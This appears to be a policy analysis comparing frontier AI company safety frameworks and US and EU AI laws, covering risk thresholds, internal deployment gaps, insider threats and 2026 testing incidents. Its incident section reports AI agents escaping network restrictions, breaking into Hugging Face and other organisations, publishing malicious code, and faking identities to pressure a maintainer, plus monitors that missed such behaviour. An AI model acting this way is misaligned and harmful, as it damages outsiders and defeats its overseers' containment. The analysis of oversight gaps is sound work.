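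OpenAI could reply that a threshold nobody can test gives little protection. Google DeepMind partly avoids this problem. Its lower threshold for misalignment applies when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind therefore has a reason to act when it is unsure how dangerous a model is, whereas OpenAI's criteria treat uncertainty about how to measure a risk as a reason not to track it yet.

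### Which risks each company covers

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behavior. The companies' current policies match this list only roughly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons and, in what Meta describes as a new section, loss of control.

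In the table below, "threshold" means the company has described a level of ability or an outcome that calls for action. "Under study" means the company names the risk without setting a threshold, and "absent" means the risk has no category of its own.

| Risk | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
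| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Under study | Under study | Threshold | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, as part of loss of control | Threshold | Absent |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Threshold | Under study | Threshold, mostly exploratory | Threshold | Threshold |
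| Persuasion and manipulation | Absent | Referred to other policies | Under study | Threshold, exploratory | Absent |

Only chemical and biological weapons have a threshold in every column. OpenAI's two columns differ because it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. When OpenAI published that document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Of the two documents, only the Frontier Governance Framework includes thresholds for loss of control, and only the Preparedness Framework includes the five criteria.

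Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy and loss of control among its thresholds. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) used two much broader categories, malicious use and loss of control. "Malicious use" could include almost any deliberate attack, so a reader has to check the specific thresholds under it. xAI's June 2026 version follows the safety chapter of the European code of practice and lets the company assess further risks relevant to a particular model.

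OpenAI's categories may soon change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fit the systems it was building. One reason was that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The other was that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it was a warning about what the model could do. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when it rated Astra as Critical.

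### The risks missing from Anthropic's thresholds

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation, but the policy could still cover them in other ways.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, concerns AI that dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. The last of these could include work on nuclear weapons. But for now the company tests only for the automation of AI research, arguing that this is easier to assess and that rapid progress in AI would quickly bring on the other dangers.

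Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate research covers any catastrophe that a user might cause, including a cyberattack. But a model could become a very capable hacker before it reaches that threshold, and the recommendation would not yet apply to it.

Anthropic's other documents may cover these risks, so the missing thresholds do not show that the company ignores cyberattacks. Its risk reports must discuss the threat models behind the four thresholds "at a minimum" and explain how the company chose which risks to assess, so they can cover risks beyond those thresholds. Anthropic also uses separate compliance frameworks where a law such as California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently.

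Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, no level of hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards by itself. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework already set out a threshold to check and the consequences of reaching it. If Anthropic had built the same model, its policy would have contained no equivalent threshold.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would require developers to test their models for a set of catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, so it probably did not leave cyberattacks out of its own thresholds because it considers them a minor risk. Anthropic says it keeps its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, but it does not explain why it included cyberattacks in the proposed law and not in its thresholds.

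### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories in April 2025, citing secrecy and scarce materials. It repeated this reasoning in its Frontier Governance Framework, whose CBRN tiers describe only chemical and biological abilities.

The scarcity of fissile material is a reason to think that the nuclear risk is low. The need for classified research is a reason to doubt that a company could measure the risk by itself, but it is little evidence of how large the risk is. OpenAI accepts that governments would have to be involved, and plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help someone build a nuclear weapon undetected. It also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do.

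OpenAI's reasons fit radiological weapons less well than nuclear ones. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so its maker needs neither fissile material nor a secret warhead design. It would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, which might justify ranking it lower. OpenAI says that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and that it will study them first, but it puts both in the same category.

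Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its general CBRN threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios. The framework does not describe these scenarios, so readers cannot tell how Google DeepMind would test for nuclear and radiological risk.

### Persuasion

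Persuasion is the clearest case of companies disagreeing about a risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it was removing persuasion from the framework and would handle it through other policies. OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category either, so its promises to develop threat models and tests for those categories do not apply. The company says it still studies how its models persuade and form relationships with people.

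OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that society had to solve many of the problems. The examples it gave of its own contribution were its support for state bills on labeling the origin of AI-generated content and its role in C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for such labels.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion probably meets the requirement to be new, since OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a lower cost or larger scale. In 2021, a campaign would have needed a very large staff to hold a tailored conversation with each of a million voters.

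The answer for the other criteria depends on how one describes the harm. A campaign that changes an election result does its damage on a known date, and nobody can easily rerun the election. A loss of trust in the news happens gradually and is perhaps reversible. Either could eventually contribute to thousands of deaths, for example through a war or a failed vaccination campaign, but many other causes would also be involved. OpenAI could reasonably consider such a path too uncertain to track, but saying so would have been more informative.

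In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks. OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior," including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework includes a heading for it in the section on risk tiers but lists no tiers under it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of learning how to assess this one. It also argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

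This argument has some force, because one persuasive message about a tax looks much the same whether a student or a foreign intelligence service asked for it. The evidence of a covert campaign is often a pattern, such as hundreds of accounts making similar requests, which a company can see only once people are using the model. But monitoring works only where the company can see how people use the model, and it finds a campaign only after the campaign has begun. OpenAI could also use a test before release to judge how much monitoring it will need, so it does not have to choose between testing and monitoring.

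Google DeepMind does have a threshold, which a model crosses if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably add harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model widely, the company must assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind calls its work on the subject exploratory and says it may change substantially.

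The two companies also agree on much of the reasoning. Google DeepMind notes that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself. It concludes that very costly security for the model's weights is not justified, but it keeps the threshold. This fits the framework's stated aim of addressing risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's criteria either include a risk or exclude it, so a harm that is somewhat slower or easier to repair can lose its threshold altogether.

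Critics objected to OpenAI's decision at the time. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded." He added that other companies did some of the same things, but did not think this excused OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind for adding manipulation to its framework. It also credits OpenAI for regularly reporting the malicious uses it has disrupted, which supports OpenAI's claim that it does some of this work elsewhere.

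Experiments could settle part of this dispute. If researchers found that a model changed people's minds more often than skilled human persuaders did, the case for a threshold would be stronger, because OpenAI could no longer easily argue that the ability is too hard to test. OpenAI could still argue that winning a debate falls far short of causing thousands of deaths.

Suppose a chatbot secretly tried to shift its users' political views and barely moved them. That result would help OpenAI's case, because hidden campaigns would look less dangerous. But a campaign does not need to hide its argument if people will listen anyway, so researchers would also have to test open persuasion.

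A model could prove very persuasive in such experiments without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires evidence of harm on a severe scale in high-stakes situations. The framework does not list those situations or quantify the harm.

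## Which stages of development and which people do the company frameworks leave out?

The frameworks are weakest on the stages before public release and on the people a company already trusts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise to assess a major new model by the time they offer it to the public. They promise less about models still in training, under test or in use by their own staff, and they relax some rules for employees and trusted testers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against outside organizations.

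### From training to open release

The table compares the companies' rules at each stage. OpenAI's column draws on both its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Publishes risk reports every three to six months, with no test tied to a model's progress in training | Requires safeguards during development at the Critical level | Secures the weights of models that reach a threshold, but does not require safeguards on use |
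| Testing | Has no separate rule for containing tests | Runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default | Has no separate rule for containing tests |
| Use by staff | Reports on models with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Covers "some cases" in its governance framework | Requires safeguards for high-risk uses at the research and misalignment thresholds, but not at the misuse thresholds |
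| Limited release | Exempts some trusted users from its filters | Has no exemption for small releases in its governance framework | May skip its capability assessment if the release is low-risk |
| Public release | Publishes a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Tests the model and withholds it if the remaining risk is too high | Tests the model and must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
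| Open release of weights | Has no separate rule | Has no separate rule in its governance framework | May accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |

From October 2024, Anthropic planned a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods) or after six months of other improvements. Its current policy has no such trigger, so a model could finish training between two risk reports.

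Google DeepMind's rules for securing model weights apply to any model that reaches a threshold, even one the company never releases. But at the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires safeguards on people's use of the model "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development."

If Google DeepMind gave a thousand employees a model that had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, its framework would not require filters on their requests. If the model had crossed a threshold for automated research, the company would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk" internal use. It defines this as use, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threat scenarios.

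OpenAI's governance framework covers models released to outsiders and some internal use where a model might get around oversight, but it does not specify which internal uses qualify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives internal use more attention. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, welcomes the framework's coverage of misalignment during internal deployment but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

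Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports only if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this covers any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports would omit an internal model that was much better at helping to design a biological weapon, but no more dangerous in those two respects, until its public release. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind, but staff could use the model for months before Anthropic makes that determination.

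Companies have good reasons to treat internal use differently. Employees are few and known to the company, and researchers need to study models without safeguards. Internal use can also reveal problems before public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed them, and the company paused access. But staff were using the model before anyone knew about these failures.

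At the next stage, a company may share a model with a few outsiders. Google DeepMind can skip its capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if it first decides that the remaining risk would be acceptable "even if the model has reached" a threshold. This exemption makes sense if the main danger is misuse, because twenty vetted testers are less likely to misuse a model than millions of strangers. Limiting access to trusted testers gives less protection if the model itself acts harmfully, since their good intentions do not prevent that.

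Anthropic's policy is less clear about small releases. It requires an analysis when the company "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model, but does not define "publicly". A model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners might not be covered.

All three companies make their strongest promises about public release, but even here Google DeepMind keeps some discretion. It reassesses an updated model only if the model has become materially more capable and the company believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may also conclude that its own release adds little risk.

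An open release lets anyone download a model's weights and run it without the company's controls. Google DeepMind may accept less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Some loosening is unavoidable, because published weights cannot be kept secret. This exception waives only the security requirement, so the company must still judge the risk of misuse acceptable. That should be hard for a model above a weapons threshold, because Google DeepMind warns that people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The company does not explain how it would weigh the benefits against this risk.

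### Employees and other insiders

An insider could steal a model's weights or misuse a model they already have access to. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in its ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," such as very skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic's changelog does not define "sophisticated."

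Anthropic justified the change separately for each danger that ASL-3 addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it argued that few employees could steal a model. It also thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, than through theft. In its scenarios for automated research, AI systems sabotage the company from within, which generally does not require anyone to steal the weights.

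One weakness in the argument about weapons is that a single thief could publish the weights and give many people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but it does not limit how many people could use the stolen copy. Anthropic could answer that a spy would probably keep the model secret and that a jailbreak is still the easier route. This would show that theft is the smaller risk, but not that it is too small to guard against.

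Google DeepMind disagrees with the argument about automated research. It warns that someone with unrestricted access to a model that accelerates AI development could use it to build more powerful models. It therefore recommends stronger security at the threshold for such models than at its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

The change also drew attention because of its timing. Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Its policy barred it from deploying a model that needed ASL-3 protections until they were ready, so a reader could reasonably suspect that Anthropic removed a requirement it was about to fail. But a company might also study its threat scenarios most closely when it is about to apply a standard. Readers would need to know whether Anthropic could have met the earlier version to judge its motives, and the changelog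 does not show this.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on insiders at its threshold for automated research, where its non-binding recommendation for the industry covers even malicious employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic itself plans to use AI to search its development logs for signs of trouble, including concerning behavior by employees.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened its protection against theft by insiders by raising its recommended security for the misuse thresholds to a new "Security Level 2+," which may include a dedicated insider risk team and background checks for people with sensitive access. GovAI's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) welcomes this change but criticizes the framework for not specifying who is responsible for which decisions and who can block a release.

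Google DeepMind does less about misuse by employees. It considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient for now. Because it does not require misuse safeguards for internal deployment, an employee with legitimate access to a model above the biological threshold might be able to use it without any filter.

OpenAI screens and trains its staff and contractors, and it monitors its systems for unusual activity. It does not specify how skilled or well-connected an insider these measures should stop.

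### The testing incidents of 2026

Evaluators often switch off a model's usual safeguards when they test its hacking ability, to find out the most it can do. In 2026, three organizations found that agents in such tests had acted against real targets.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in, and in August it published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* followed on August 4.

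| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | May to July 2026, reaching Hugging Face in July | January 2026 in one case, April or later in the others | July 25 to 28, 2026 |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Scale | Agents from many separate runs worked together | Four incidents in seven runs, each with one agent | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
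| Consequences | Agents entered OpenAI's research systems and dozens of Hugging Face servers | Agents entered the systems of several outside organizations | AISI found no real-world harm |

An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some of it into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. One of its teams had noticed unapproved internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

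In Anthropic's most damaging case, four runs attacked the same real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. The model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

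Such failures were rare in Anthropic's tests. Its first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The review missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a seventh harmful run, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But a company that runs this many tests can expect even a very rare failure eventually.

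AISI saw a much higher rate of unsanctioned actions under unusual conditions, with open internet access and some faulty instructions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort. In the worst of them, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

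### Which framework rules applied?

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covered these tests. The companies' own frameworks covered them only in part.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against High risks before deployment, and OpenAI never planned to deploy the research model. It also requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but in July OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The company did promise that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee would review the incident under the framework.

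OpenAI's governance framework fits the events better. It defines loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user," and it covers some internal cases in which models get around oversight. But outsiders cannot tell whether these events were among those cases. The damage was also far below the framework's legal threshold for severe harm.

OpenAI had also promised isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. It had these in July, but the agents got past them, so a safeguard that the framework covered failed. The larger gap was that OpenAI was not monitoring these tests, though it was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest uses.

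Anthropic's January incident took place under version 2.2 of its policy. Since 2024, the ASL-3 standard had called for access controls and monitoring during safety testing. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Whether this met the standard is debatable, especially since the incident involved an early version of a model that may not have needed ASL-3 protections.

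The later incidents happened under version 3 of the policy, which has no equivalent rule for testing. The policy's misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but Anthropic ran these tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. One of the models was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, so it probably did not pose the "significantly" greater risk that would have put it in a risk report.

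No company framework binds AISI, which is a government body. Companies relax their rules for trusted testers like AISI, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let it switch off some of their filters. AISI did not intend to misuse the models, but the agents still targeted real people.

Google DeepMind's rules would have left similar gaps. If one of the company's models had behaved this way in an internal test, the misuse rules would not have required any safeguards on its use. The misalignment rules would have applied only if the model had reached the relevant threshold and the company had classed the test as a high-risk internal deployment. A hacking test with the safeguards off might count as one, but the framework does not mention such tests.

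Many of these exemptions rest on the assumption that the danger comes from people with bad intentions, in which case a company can reduce the risk by limiting access to a few people it trusts. But nobody intended harm in these incidents. The agents were trying to complete tasks, some of which they could not solve as intended, and they had fewer safeguards than paying customers would have encountered. OpenAI later found that its production setup could make such a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test.

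The companies can fairly reply that their frameworks concern catastrophes and that these incidents were not catastrophes, although OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. They also need to test models without safeguards to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. But neither point explains why the tests lacked reliable containment and monitoring, which companies can use without necessarily hiding what a model can do.

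Anthropic's view of its own incidents also changed. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents seemed to believe the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. A secure test environment would probably have prevented the incidents, but it would not have corrected this behavior.

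### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in August. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

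Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all." Anthropic has asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, confirm that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

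Both companies checked whether their new monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior, but that one of its monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what behavior to look for when they ran the tests.

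None of the three companies promises in these documents to warn or compensate outside organizations that its agents harm during a test, though OpenAI's governance framework provides for deciding whether to contact outsiders after an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic did notify the organizations they could reach, Anthropic three days after it identified the first incidents.

The companies announced most of these changes in blog posts. OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, three weeks before its first disclosure, and contains none of the new testing rules. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, but the policy doesn't require board approval for changes to practices that appear only in blog posts.

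## What do AI safety laws leave out?

US state laws leave out harms that kill people a few at a time, and they place their main duties only on the largest developers. European law covers a wider range of harms, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model before release. Both sets of laws largely let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

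*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk," so most of their duties under the law depend on what that term means. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size and kind.

The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

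- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law then lists exceptions, one of which excludes risks from information that people can find in a substantially similar form outside a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). If a model repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook, its developer can therefore ignore the risk. But the developer cannot claim the exception because a rival's model gives the same answer. SB 53 is stricter on this point than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which let the company consider what rivals have already released.

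California's SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the armed forces used a model in a lawful strike that killed 60 people, those deaths would not count. Nor does the law apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. States have little power to regulate the federal government anyway, but these exclusions mean the law does little about some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

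The last listed exception excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exception adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

A separate clause, more important for financial harm, excludes falls in the value of shares from what counts as a loss of property. If AI agents set off a panic that wiped $100 billion off the stock market, none of that sum would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

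### Which developers and models the state laws cover

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training. A company that trains such a model is a "large" developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a framework and report to the state on risks from internal use. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

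The law defines large developers by their revenue, so a start-up could raise $10 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models, yet not count as large until its revenue reached the threshold. The computing threshold can also miss capable models. If better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with a third of the computing power, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need about 0.67 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover it.

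California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

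SB 53 is stricter about internal use than some company frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

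But the law sets no minimum standard for these safeguards, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. A company must publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, and giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Staff could therefore use a powerful model for a year before the company had to publish a report on it.

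New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. That test would have covered well-funded start-ups with few sales. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and its exceptions almost word for word.

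The two laws still differ on some points.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail," how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state office accepts |
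| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Models outside the state | No specific rule | Exempt, unless someone develops, deploys or operates them at least partly in New York |
| Academic research | No specific exemption | Exempt at accredited New York colleges and universities |
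| Conflicts with federal contracts | The contract prevails | No specific rule |

New York's office can also write its own rules and may consider requiring more reporting, so it could learn about a wider range of problems without a new law.

Illinois has passed a similar law, with the same 50-person figure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework begins there in January 2028. The law firm considers the three states' rules a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three. If so, the gaps these laws share exist nationwide. Congress could still replace the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would override them and create a federal power to block unsafe models.

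### Europe's wider list of harms

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models using the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice requires signatories to always assess four risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A signatory must judge whether each risk is acceptable and, if not, keep adding safeguards until it is.

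Neither California's nor New York's definition includes manipulation. The Code is probably why OpenAI includes manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but not in its Preparedness Framework.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI (2025), these include risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, such as major accidents and damage to democratic processes. This duty could cover many harms that the state laws exclude, but the company is the first to judge which of these risks its model poses, and it may find none if it does not look carefully.

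The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to developers of AI models and "not AI systems," the products that companies build with models. If a small firm builds a counseling chatbot on a large company's model, the firm has no duties under this chapter. The large company must consider how such software could affect its model's risks, as far as is reasonably foreseeable. Other parts of the AI Act regulate some AI systems directly.

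Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do not sign must show it another way. The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright, so it made the same safety commitments as the others. Meta declined to sign.

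### Sixty deaths in one attack, or in sixty conversations

The words "single incident" greatly affect what these laws cover. Suppose a group uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent, releases it in a train station and kills 60 people. A company covered by California's or New York's law must plan for a foreseeable risk of this kind, because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and more than 50 people died in one incident. The exceptions include cases where the same advice was already available, for instance in a textbook.

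Now suppose that over a year, 60 people separately ask the model about an illness or thoughts of suicide. The model gives each of them a harmful answer, and all 60 die. The total is the same, but these are 60 incidents with one death each, and the definition requires more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Even 6,000 such deaths would not meet it.

A lawyer might argue that the deaths resulted from a single incident, such as the company's release of a faulty update. This could satisfy the size requirement, but harmful health advice is not on the list of things the model must have done. Legislators would have to change both parts of the definition to cover these deaths.

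According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered deaths or serious injuries only if more than 100 resulted from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct." Sixty deaths would have been too few, but 120 from one course of conduct might have been enough. The final law covers smaller attacks than the draft did, but makes it harder to count separate deaths together.

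The definition also excludes some single attacks because it covers only certain kinds of model involvement. If a man used a chatbot to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives and killed 60 people, the death toll would meet the size threshold. But the risk would fall outside the definition because the model did not help with a listed weapon, escape anyone's control or carry out the attack itself.

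The table applies several definitions to the three cases.

| Definition | Nerve agent kills 60 | Ordinary bomb kills 60 | 60 people die after separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Meets it, unless an exception applies | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |
| EU code of practice | A named risk, whatever the number of deaths | Depends on whether the risk is systemic | Depends on whether the risk is systemic |
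| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Too few deaths |
| Anthropic's policy | Probably too small | Probably too small | Probably too small |

It is harder to say whether the conversations would count as a systemic risk under Europe's AI Act, which describes such risks as ones whose effects can spread at scale. A company could argue that 60 deaths among hundreds of millions of users are too few to count. A regulator could answer that the same model gave all 60 answers and could give many more. The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents, and one death can qualify, so the Commission might learn about the deaths one at a time even if the company had never listed the risk.

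There is a reasonable case for the single-incident rule. When one person dies after a conversation with a chatbot, the family can sue, and a court can examine what happened. SB 53 leaves such claims alone, since it states that its duties add to those in other laws. But a catastrophe may cause more damage than any company could pay for, so it makes sense to require precautions in advance.

But this reasoning depends on someone noticing the deaths. The company may be able to see that hundreds of conversations followed the same pattern, when each family sees only one. SB 53 does not require the company to look for such patterns or publish what it finds. A reporting duty for repeated deaths would fill this gap without treating each death as a catastrophe.

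### Does European law cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but this exemption does not cover real-world testing (MLex, 2026). A separate exemption covers models used only for scientific research. These rules let researchers experiment freely, which is sensible as long as the effects stay in the laboratory.

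OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Lawyers and lawmakers disagree about whether the testing exemption protects the two companies.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act's duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting probably did not apply to OpenAI. Those duties cover models already on the market, but the main model in the incident was unreleased and the test was internal. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories of the Code must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but on Küsters's reading OpenAI had no such duty.

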